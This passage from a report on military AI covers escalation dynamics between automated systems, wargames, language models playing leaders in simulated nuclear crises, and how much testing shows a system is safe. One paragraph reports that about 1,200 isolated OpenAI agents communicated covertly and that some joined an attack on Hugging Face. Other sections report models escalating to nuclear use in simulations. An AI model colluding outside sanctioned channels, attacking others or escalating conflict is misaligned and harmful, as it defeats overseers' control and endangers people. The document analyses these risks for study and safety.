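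Opposing sides' machines interact without shared rules or test data, and each side has good reason to hide how its system works. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI system patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it. The developers could miss this problem even after testing their system thoroughly against their own assumptions about the other side's behavior.

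*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, classifies the failures by what the agents are trying to do. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they fail to cooperate even where all would gain. In collusion, they cooperate when their owners or the public would want them not to. The obvious danger within a force or an alliance is miscoordination, and between opponents it is conflict.

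Machines can collude even when they have a single owner, so collusion is a concern for armies too. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes a July test in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

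A commander who relies on separate agents to check one another needs evidence that they remain independent. Without that evidence, agreement among ten agents might be no more reliable than the output of one.

Hammond and colleagues also name seven factors that make these failures more likely. The table adds a possible military example of each.

| Risk factor | What it means | Possible military example |
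|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide or distort them | An allied system withholds the secret source behind a warning, so another system ignores it |
| Network effects | Errors or changes spread through the connections between agents | One false track appears in several headquarters and looks like several sightings |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful behaviour | Developers reward drones for winning exercises, and the drones learn to attack early |
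| Destabilising dynamics | Agents' responses to one another feed on themselves | Two patrol systems answer each approach with a closer one |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | Neither side's system can show that it will stop if the other does |
| Emergent agency | A group shows abilities or goals that its members lack | A swarm pursues a target that no single drone would have chosen |
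| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new ways to attack them | An enemy corrupts one agent and reaches the rest through its messages |

### How a small disturbance grows

The arithmetic of destabilising dynamics is simple. Imagine two uncrewed patrol boats from opposing navies. A gust of wind pushes Red's boat 100 metres towards Blue's. Blue's software reads this as an approach and answers with a move k1 times as large. Red's software answers Blue's move with one k2 times as large. After one full round, the original 100 metres has become 100·k1·k2, and after n rounds

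size of the move = 100·(k1·k2)ⁿ

If k1·k2 is below 1, the moves shrink each round and the boats settle down. If it is above 1, the moves grow each round, even though only a gust of wind set them off.

| Blue's response (k1) | Red's response (k2) | k1·k2 | Move after 5 rounds | Move after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 19 m | 4 m |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.90 | 59 m | 35 m |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 100 m | 100 m |
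| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 259 m | 673 m |

A Red boat that nearly doubles every move it responds to is harmless if its opponent's reactions are weak enough, while two boats that each overreact by only 10% will escalate. Stability is therefore a property of the pair rather than of either boat, and neither navy controls the whole pair or can measure it.

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon accidentally let their automated prices respond to each other. Biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of the out-of-print textbook *The Making of a Fly*, and he found two new copies on sale for more than $1.7 million each. He watched the prices for a week and worked out the rules, which he describes in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), preserved by the AI Incident Database. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later,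 bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The Register (2011) published the same two factors.

Each rule made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. Together, the rules raised both prices by almost 27% a round (0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268), doubling them about every three rounds. Bordeebook's price peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's program then lowered its price to $134.97. From there, the two programs would need about 51 daily rounds to return to the peak.

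Neither program had a bug in the usual sense. Each would have set one price and kept it if its competitor's price had been fixed. This is a small example of why test results for components do not carry over to the assembled system. Both programs lacked what Eisen called a "sanity check", such as a rule against pricing a used textbook above $1,000.

A commander might not have weeks to notice the problem, as the booksellers did. Suppose k1·k2 is 1.05 and a person needs a minute to understand what is going on and step in. If each round takes 20 seconds, the machines complete three rounds in that minute and the disturbance grows by 16%. If each round takes one second, they complete 60 rounds and the disturbance grows to nearly 19 times its original size. Faster machines can therefore make a mildly unstable pair dangerous even if neither responds more strongly in each round.

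Even a stable pair can magnify errors that keep recurring. If k1·k2 is 0.9 and sensor noise adds a new 100-metre disturbance every round, the moves build up towards 100 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 1,000 metres. If k1·k2 is 0.5, they level off at 200 metres. A navy that wants a safety margin therefore needs the product to be well below 1, especially if its sensors are poor.

Unlike the systems in the model, real systems respond to many things at once, and sometimes do nothing until a threshold is crossed and then respond abruptly. The model's most serious limitation is probably that k values can change in a crisis. A navy might estimate an opponent's usual response from years of peacetime encounters, only for that estimate to be useless in a crisis.

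### The 2010 flash crash

Financial markets have more experience than armed forces do with fast machines that have conflicting goals. On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day.

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. In an already nervous market, a fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and then rapidly sold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding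 only about 200 more. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster, even though much of the extra volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Some individual shares were still falling, and a few trades went through at a penny or at $100,000 a share. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

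In 2015 US prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of also contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. Eisen similarly thought that anyone who knew the booksellers' rules could predict their prices and exploit them. In war, the enemy has a strong incentive to look for such rules. If a system always sends aircraft towards a certain kind of radar signal, an enemy can use cheap decoys to control where those aircraft go.

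Regulators responded with more circuit breakers, rules that stop trading automatically after a sharp move. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013, exchanges also blocked trades outside a price band that moves with the market. A breaker triggers regardless of why prices are falling. It interrupts the loop long enough for people to look at what is happening, and for traders who withdrew because the prices made no sense to return.

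### What could be a circuit breaker between enemies?

A financial exchange can stop a crash because it sees every order, can halt all the traders at once and can cancel trades afterwards. Nobody has these powers over two hostile forces. If one side pauses alone, the other may attack during the pause, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

One side can stop such a spiral by itself if it brings k1·k2 below 1. Profnath could have done so by setting its price below 0.787 times bordeebook's. Experts who took part in a tabletop game run by the American institutions CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a compatible conclusion. According to Breaking Defense, they thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to adopt them, or agreed and then broke them. They saw this as the best way to reduce the risk of accidents and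 of escalation driven by algorithms.

The rule that a machine always answers with less than it receives should limit only what the machine may do on its own authority, and commanders should remain free to do more. Otherwise, an opponent who knows the rule can keep pushing and gain a little each time. Red's boat could automatically answer an approach by moving at most half as far, and after three exchanges it could hold its position and call an officer. The opponent would gain at most a few hundred metres before facing a person, who may be less predictable.

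Interception and retaliation probably need different rules. A ship under missile attack has to keep shooting missiles down, so a circuit breaker should not switch off its defences. Firing at the launcher, moving more forces forward or raising the alert level elsewhere can usually wait longer, and these actions are the most likely to make the other side respond. A breaker could therefore block them while leaving interception running. The distinction is less clear when a launcher is about to fire again, and designers would have to decide in advance how the breaker should treat such cases.

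Opponents could also agree on minimum distances or on a direct line for reporting malfunctions, although such agreements raise problems of trust and verification. Any safeguard needs testing as part of the whole system because it can backfire, as putting the Patriot launchers on standby did in 2003.

### Evidence from wargames with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, tested some of these ideas in a wargame. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. In *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the lead researcher, Yuna Wong, explains that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could lead to equally fast escalation.

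RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in its wargame led to inadvertent escalation. Before playing, the team had wondered whether machines might destroy one another without anybody caring, but the fighting spread until people died, and Wong says it was "a different game after that". RAND concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

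Players also showed resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because a change meant as a message to the enemy's leaders also affects what the machines do. A government that gives its drones more freedom as a warning also shortens each round and takes people out of it, so it has less control over what follows if the warning fails.

RAND called the study exploratory, and the players were people using imagined machines. The study shows that experts find such a spiral plausible and illustrates how one might unfold, but it can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

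CSIS, a think tank in Washington, ran crisis games in early 2023. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, randomly varying the level of AI in a rival power's forces and how much players knew about it had no observable effect on strategy. Players still combined diplomatic, economic and other tools. This need not contradict RAND's findings, because CSIS's games examined how people behave when a rival has AI, while RAND's examined what might happen once the machines are acting. Leaders could easily choose the same sensible strategy in both cases and still lose control of its execution in one of them.

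### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can now have language models, the technology behind chatbots, play the leaders in a simulated crisis. This is much cheaper than hiring experts, and researchers can repeat the same crisis many times. The nuclear rates in the table below are shares of different things, so comparing them does not show whether models have become more or less aggressive.

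| Study | Models | What the researchers ran | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues, 2024 | 5 | 150 simulations, each with eight nations and 14 turns | Nuclear strikes were at most 0.21% of actions for four models, and about 7% for a fifth that had no safety training |
| Payne, 2026 | 3 | 21 two-player games with 329 turns | Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of its games |
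| Jensen and colleagues, 2026 | 8 | 151 scenarios turned into 9,514 single questions, each asked five times | Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of escalation answers |
| League and Dawson, 2026 | Not named | Three versions of a border crisis, a few runs each | No war in two versions; nuclear use in the version that gave one side a set objective |

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this research. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight invented nations and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. With GPT-3.5, the average score in a neutral scenario rose from 10.15 to 26.02. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it jumped by more than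 half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, although disarmament was available and brought benefits.

These models are now outdated. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear strike, and most increases in escalation scores over the two weeks were not statistically significant. The results are best treated as an early demonstration that interacting models can behave erratically.

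*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in crises over alliances, resources or a regime's survival. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, so neither could see the other's move first. Sometimes the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

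In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations. Opponents escalated in response to threats more often than they complied, as might happen in a pair with k1·k2 above 1, though Payne did not estimate this product. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but never used any. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level.

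GPT-5.2's games show why an opponent's past behaviour can be a bad guide to what it will do next. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one crisis it was restrained for 18 turns. On the last turn, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Measurements from the games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate under one. However, only certain scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

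*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a larger scale, but without interaction. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI asked eight models about 380,000 multiple-choice questions in which the model advised a real country. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of every model's escalation answers, so nearly all the nuclear choices were threats. Models chose a nuclear option most often when advising North Korea (31% on average) and least often when advising the United States (10%). This difference may reflect the countries' different nuclear doctrines rather than bias.

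The most useful result for machine-to-machine interaction is that the models' answers were inconsistent. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times with the options reordered, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 this rose to 42%. An opponent would find such an adviser hard to predict, and the random changes in its answers would act like the repeated gusts of wind in the patrol boat example. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent escalation answers but also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of them, so consistency alone isn't a sign of safety.

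Scale AI also makes Defense Llama, a military language model listed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such systems. The team has released its scenarios, prompts and answers, so others can check the work.

### What do the simulations show about real command?

The strongest doubts come from League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They expected their AI players to escalate. In the first version of their simulated border crisis, two nuclear powers set their own goals and avoided war. They still avoided it in the second version, which gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that earlier studies measured the effect of the game's objectives more than any tendency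 of the models to escalate.

They admit that a few runs cannot prove this. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's and Rivera's chose from a menu, so the menu could be the cause. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that menus affect answers. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. But most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an option already on the list.

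Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the training data. Scholars have written much more about threats and deterrence than about how crises end quietly, so a model trained on their texts may learn mostly how to escalate. Rivera and colleagues suggested the same in 2024. If this explanation is right, armed forces would need to change the models, whereas if League and Dawson are right, they would need to be careful about the goals they set. The second explanation is only slightly more comforting, because a military system will nearly always have a goal, and it is fairly normal for a government to want a dispute resolved on its own terms.

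Simulated crises also end in very different ways. Every one of Payne's games had a winner, and most ended in a knockout. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes other AI simulations in which stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining were the most common results, and nuclear use was usually limited. The studies used different games, so the difference in results may not come from the models. Without some outside standard, researchers cannot tell which results better reflect how often real crises would escalate.

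Human players are an imperfect standard for judging language models in wargames. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. But experts in a game do not face real deaths either, and League and Dawson point out that games give human players a strong bias towards action. Nobody has data on how leaders behave in a nuclear war between nuclear powers, because there has never been one.

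These players also differ greatly from a military command. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model is much more likely to summarise intelligence or draft options than to choose a strike. It could still affect the outcome if an officer accepts its framing of the crisis, but none of the four studies in the table included an officer. The studies also did not test the systems that armed forces have set up, with their own instructions, documents and tools.

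The research also emphasises nuclear crises between language models, even though encounters between patrol boats, drones and air defences will be far more common. These encounters involve different software and leave less time to react. Engineers could study them with real equipment. Two teams from one country could build patrol systems without seeing each other's code, then let them meet on a test range while a third team measured how each system responded. The test would show how often two reasonable designs become unstable together and whether a cap on automatic responses stops the instability, though it would reveal little about how a Chinese or Russian system behaves.

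The argument about language models should take less work to settle. League and Dawson propose using one model and one scenario, and varying whether players choose their own goals or receive them and whether they write their moves or pick from a list. They think a few hundred runs would be enough.

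## How much testing shows that an AI system is safe to field?

A target classifier is one of the easier military AI systems to test. It labels pictures, for example as "tank" or "bus", and gives the same picture the same label every time unless somebody retrains it. Systems that change while in use are harder to test. Even with a fixed classifier, testers need tens of thousands of trials to show that serious errors are rare, and a classifier that passes every trial may still fail in a war.

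### Counting trials

Suppose testers want to show that a classifier makes a serious error, such as labelling a bus as a missile launcher, less than once in 10,000 uses. Call the error rate p. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, and if the uses are independent, the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Since a bad classifier can get lucky, testers choose n so that one with an error rate of p would get through without an error only 5% of the time. This is what 95% confidence means here:

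(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, this gives about 29,960 trials without a single error. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by p. If testers allow one error, they need the chance of seeing no errors or one error to be 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n·p·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

That raises the number to about 47,400. Testers should decide in advance how many errors they will allow. If they plan to allow none, see one and then continue to 47,400, they have given the classifier two chances to pass, which puts their confidence a little below 95%.

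| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Time for the error-free test at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | 30 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 29,960 | about 47,400 | 300 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 82 years |

Good classifiers often fail such a test. One that errs once in 20,000 uses has half the allowed error rate but only a 22% chance of completing 29,960 trials without an error. Even one that errs once in 100,000 uses has only a 74% chance.

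One serious error in 10,000 decisions isn't an especially strict standard either. At that rate, a classifier that made one decision about each of the 13,000 targets US forces struck in Operation Epic Fury would make 1.3 serious errors on average.

The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years and probably kill about 96 people. Google's self-driving cars had covered only about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

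Classifier testers have an advantage over car companies because a computer can label 29,960 recorded pictures quickly. That many trials would be impractical if each one were a flight or a field exercise. But if 30,000 pictures show the same 300 vehicles, each filmed 100 times, the testers may have little more than 300 independent trials, only enough to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100.

### Trials that do not resemble the war

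In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Strigini (2025) points out that the RAND calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Armed forces can't count on an AI system or its use staying the same. The 2023 National Academies committee was certain that deployed models would meet conditions missing from their training data.

The overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates in different conditions. Say a classifier errs once in 100,000 uses in clear weather and once in 100 in snow. Testers who work only in clear weather will probably see no errors in 29,960 trials. If a fifth of the uses in the next war happen in snow, the real error rate is

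0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

or about 1 in 500. This is 20 times the rate that the test appeared to rule out, and a million more trials in clear weather would not have exposed the problem.

The testers could add snow, but they would first have to think of it and guess how often it will occur. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an IDA paper by Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), argues that for complex autonomous systems nobody is likely to know the right mix of conditions, even without an enemy. There are also far too many combinations of inputs, missions and internal states to test even a representative sample.

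An enemy can also change the mix of conditions by attacking in snow once it learns that snow causes errors. The error rate in use then moves towards the rate for the worst condition the enemy can arrange, and the average error rate from the test range matters much less.

Retraining also changes the system, so strictly speaking the trial count restarts at zero. The Pentagon's operational test office recommended that systems with lethal effects go through another operational test before each substantive update reaches the field. The National Academies committee agreed but expected most later versions to need shorter tests, depending on how much had changed. However, retraining a network on pictures of snow can alter its answers on pictures of sand, so testers need some reason to believe that the old results still apply before they shorten a test.

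### Decisions without a known right answer

On a range, testers know which vehicle is the tank because they put it there. They have no known correct answer to check against when a system judges whether an approaching aircraft is hostile or which of three convoys a commander should strike first. They also can't reliably judge the decision by the mission's outcome, since a mission can fail after a good decision or succeed after a bad one.

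*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), another IDA study, found no reliable, objective measure of whether a system had chosen the right goal. It suggests measuring progress during a mission, as a football coach counts the yards gained on each play as well as the final score. Experts could also examine how the system reached its choice. Both are sensible ways to find poor decisions, but neither can establish a very low error rate. If the experts misjudge one case in 1,000, they will make about 30 mistakes in 29,960 trials, while a system at the limit of one error in 10,000 would make about three. If the same experts labelled the training data, the system may have learned their mistakes, which they would then mark as correct.

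Accurate marking is not enough, because technical measures of how a system or one of its modules performs may not track how well the system does in operations (CNAS, 2025). A classifier could label 99.99% of vehicles correctly and still be of little use if it takes too long or if its few errors are all on the vehicles that matter most.

### One model in a thousand machines

Copies of one model share their faults, and Sparrow and colleagues warn that the copies may fail at the same moment across a whole force. The trial count concerns only the average failure rate, so it doesn't capture this danger.

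If each of 1,000 drones has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error on a mission, the fleet will average one error every ten missions. If the errors are independent, they will nearly always come one at a time. If the drones always fail together, 9,999 missions in 10,000 will have no errors, and all 1,000 drones will err on the remaining one. The average is the same, but a force that can absorb an occasional stray drone may not survive the loss of its entire fleet, and 1,000 attacks on the wrong targets could widen a war.

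Shared faults also mean that a large test can provide much less evidence than its size suggests. If the 1,000 drones all succeed or fail together, testers who fly them together 30 times can report 30,000 flights but have run only 30 independent trials. Thirty successes show only that the error rate is below about 10%.

People who take the same course also make the same mistakes, as the Patriot crews did in 2003. Their experience and temperament still make them differ more than copies of a program do. An armed force could get some of that variety by buying classifiers from two suppliers, though classifiers trained on the same pictures may well have the same blind spots.

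### What contractors keep from testers

Testers could need fewer trials if they understood how a system reaches its answers. Porter and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds the edge of the road by looking for painted lines. A tester who knows this can predict without a trial that the car will fail on a gravel road. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs might drive the car thousands of miles on paved roads without discovering the problem.

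Contractors have sometimes denied testers this knowledge. Programmes that Porter and colleagues had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, and also refused to let them attach instruments, because the programmes wanted to protect their algorithms. The commercial motive is understandable, but the government was left to judge systems that their developers understood far better.

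Access also matters after an accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Early reports suggested that the car had detected her. Before investigators had finished, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations for the crash. The software might have misclassified her as something harmless, misjudged her position or wrongly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. It might also have identified the danger but left the braking to the safety driver. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and an engineer can't tell them apart by watching the car from outside.

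### The 2023 Air Force study and what followed

The National Academies committee that studied Air Force testing in 2023 was mainly concerned with how to achieve sufficient confidence in systems that use AI. It did not set a number of trials. It thought the right amount of testing would depend on urgency, risk, users' needs and how predictable the system had to be. It expected users to compare an AI system with whatever did the job before. That is a fair standard, but it can be applied only if someone has measured how often the old method went wrong.

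The National Academies committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for buying, testing and maintaining AI. The service had not yet acquired any modern AI through the standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified programmes. The Pentagon's operational test office had no formal department-wide guidance on testing AI, and one of its officials told the committee that the department was "not where we need to be". The committee nevertheless judged that the Air Force was no further behind than most of the government.

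For aircraft, the Air Force first runs developmental tests, which check the engineering against the specification, and then operational tests, in which typical users try to carry out a mission. The committee found that these phases overlap for AI, because developers retrain their models as conditions change. It wanted the Air Force to test continuously from design to retirement and to give a senior official responsibility for AI testing. Continuous testing would also require aircraft to record data in a form suitable for retraining and send it back. Many commercial tools for this are designed for a fast, constant connection, which units near the front often lack.

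The Department of Defense has now issued the missing guidance in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike those in training. Programme managers must ensure that testers have access to training data and technical specifications, which addresses the refusals that Porter and colleagues described. The manual also calls for deliberate attacks on the system, prompt detection of changes in its input data, and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if the system performs badly.

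CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, says that such manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks cover how to do it. The Department of Defense published a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems in February 2025. It added another on autonomous systems that September (Department of Defense, 2025).

This is real progress, but two large gaps remain. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) until test methods for them mature. It therefore covers a target classifier but not a language model that drafts strike options. The manual also leaves testers to define how much testing is adequate. It suggests measuring how closely the test data match the operating environment, which is hard to do for a war that hasn't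 happened. The department has since cut the office that wrote the manual.

Another proposal is to examine how a programme built its system. Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, written at MITRE for the Pentagon, offer checklists for this. The items include whether the requirements specify what the system should do outside the model's safe limits and when to retrain it. The answers help testers decide what to test. Pomales and Charnetzki were still looking for partners to validate the idea in pilot projects, so nobody yet knows whether programmes that score well on the checklists have fewer failures.

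### What can supplement trials?

Armed forces already field weapons whose worst failures are too rare to measure. Sparrow and colleagues note that for systems containing explosives, analysts typically have to show that the chance of a catastrophic failure is below one in a million or one in 10 million. They do this with an assurance case, which combines test results with other evidence. Strigini likewise accepts RAND's conclusion about cars if accident-free miles are the only evidence. Engineers can use chemistry and physics to explain why an explosive won't go off by accident. They have no comparably reliable theory of why a neural network will keep labelling buses correctly, so the other evidence for neural networks has to come from elsewhere.

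A computer can simulate 29,960 engagements without endangering anyone, but this only measures the system's error rate in the simulation. Testers would need about 29,960 real trials to show, by comparison alone, that the simulation misleads them in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Porter and colleagues identify a deeper problem of circularity. A simulation must reproduce the features of the world that affect the system's decisions, but if the system is a black box, nobody knows which features those are.

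Recorded data from real missions avoid part of this problem for a classifier that only processes images, provided the data come from the same kind of sensor. They are less useful for a drone that can fly round an object to get a better view, because the recording can't show what the drone would have seen from the other side. Simulation is still a cheap way to find failures and decide which live trials to run, but it is much weaker as proof that failures are rare.

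Attacks by testers are more efficient than random trials because the testers deliberately search for failures. They can alter an object's appearance to fool a classifier, corrupt its training data or feed it random inputs. They can also give two different classifiers the same picture and investigate whenever the answers differ. This helps when nobody knows the right answer, but it misses errors that both classifiers share. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks don't prove that there are none, because a hostile state may have more time to search than the testers had. Porter and colleagues therefore suggest comparing how quickly an enemy can develop a new exploit with how quickly the defender can counter it.

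Formal proof can cover every case at once, which no number of trials can do. The National Academies committee considers it straightforward to prove that a route-planning algorithm is correct, but it distinguishes this from proving that a neural network detects targets correctly. The network is harder to verify partly because of its size and partly because a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. A mathematician can define the shortest route but can't completely define what a tank looks like through smoke. Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around the network. Engineers might prove, for example, that this software will never send a firing command while the navigation system reports a position outside a set area, though the guarantee would depend on the navigation system being right.

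Restricting where a system may operate helps its test conditions match the conditions of use. The classifier that fails in snow would be very reliable if it switched itself off whenever it snowed. Suppose its snow detector works 95% of the time and a fifth of encounters still happen in snow. The classifier will then make about one serious error in every 7,500 decisions, which is much better than 1 in 500 but still misses the 1 in 10,000 target. The detector therefore becomes a safety-critical system that needs its own tests. Commanders may also widen the limits under pressure, as the Army did with Patriot's automatic mode.

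Monitoring can reveal that conditions have changed since the test. Software can compare incoming pictures with the training data and raise an alarm when they start to differ. The alarm doesn't show whether the system's answers are wrong, and they can go wrong without an alarm. Counting errors is slow when they are rare. If the error rate rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there is an even chance that the next 693 uses will pass without an error. In combat, somebody also has to recognise the error, and a crew that destroys a bus after mistaking it for a launcher may record a success.

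### The case for learning by fielding

Some argue that armed forces should not wait, because they learn more by putting a reasonably good system into use, watching it and correcting it quickly. Derek Jones (2025), in the mailing-list discussion that Strigini joined, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for one hour a day, 250 days a year, they would pass 275 million miles in a little over five months and cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

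Delaying a system that makes fewer errors than people do also causes harm. Suppose crews now misidentify one vehicle in 100, and a new classifier has completed 3,000 realistic trials without an error, enough to show with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in 1,000 uses. If testers hold it back for another 27,000 trials, crews will go on making about 100 errors in every 10,000 decisions when they could be making fewer than ten. This comparison is only as reliable as the trials are realistic, but delay makes them more realistic only if testers use the time to improve them.

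Long tests can also be needlessly cautious about losing equipment. CNAS wants the Pentagon to adapt its test-safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failure in an uncrewed vehicle does not endanger people in the same way as a failure in a crewed one. Losing a few cheap drones on a range may be acceptable if it reveals a fault early.

This approach works when each failure does limited harm, people notice it, and someone can act before most of the harm occurs, as with the cars. At the human death rate, about 96 people would die over 8.8 billion miles, but human drivers would have killed as many. If the cars killed people at ten times that rate, about 11 would die in the first 100 million miles, and the company could then take the cars off the road.

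Many military AI failures become apparent in use. Crews soon notice if a reconnaissance drone loses its way when the enemy jams its signals, or if a supply program orders the wrong parts. They can report the fault, and engineers can test a correction against the conditions that caused it. Years of testing on a range without those conditions would mostly delay the discovery of such faults.

The argument is much weaker for rare and irreversible failures. A warning system might work for ten years and then make one error that starts a war. A fault that an enemy has discovered and kept secret won't appear in field data until the enemy uses it, perhaps against every copy at once. Field use also reveals little about errors that kill civilians if the force doesn't investigate the deaths, because the people who could correct the system never learn of the errors.

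Secrecy makes this last problem worse. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group that favours a moratorium on military AI until there is rigorous evidence of safety, criticises Israeli companies that hope to export AI weapons as "battle-tested". It argues that corporate secrecy and military classification prevent independent scrutiny of such systems, and cites the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel, which it links to a high civilian death toll in Gaza. Use in battle isn't evidence of a low error rate unless somebody has counted the errors.

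Porter and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on how hospitals train doctors. Newly qualified doctors start with less risky work under supervision and get more freedom after showing competence. An armed force could likewise field only a system's least risky function at first. The system would also record what it would have done in riskier situations, and testers would use those records to decide whether to give it more freedom.

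Testers could collect trials of a classifier quickly this way. If 200 aircraft each recorded ten decisions a day, they would reach 29,960 trials in 15 days. Analysts would still have to work out the right answer for each one. Most of the pictures would also come from peacetime patrols, where nobody is hiding tanks or disguising buses as launchers. Exercises against a team free to invent its own tricks would supply some of the missing cases and would be a better use of the testers' time than another 30,000 pictures from the same patrols.

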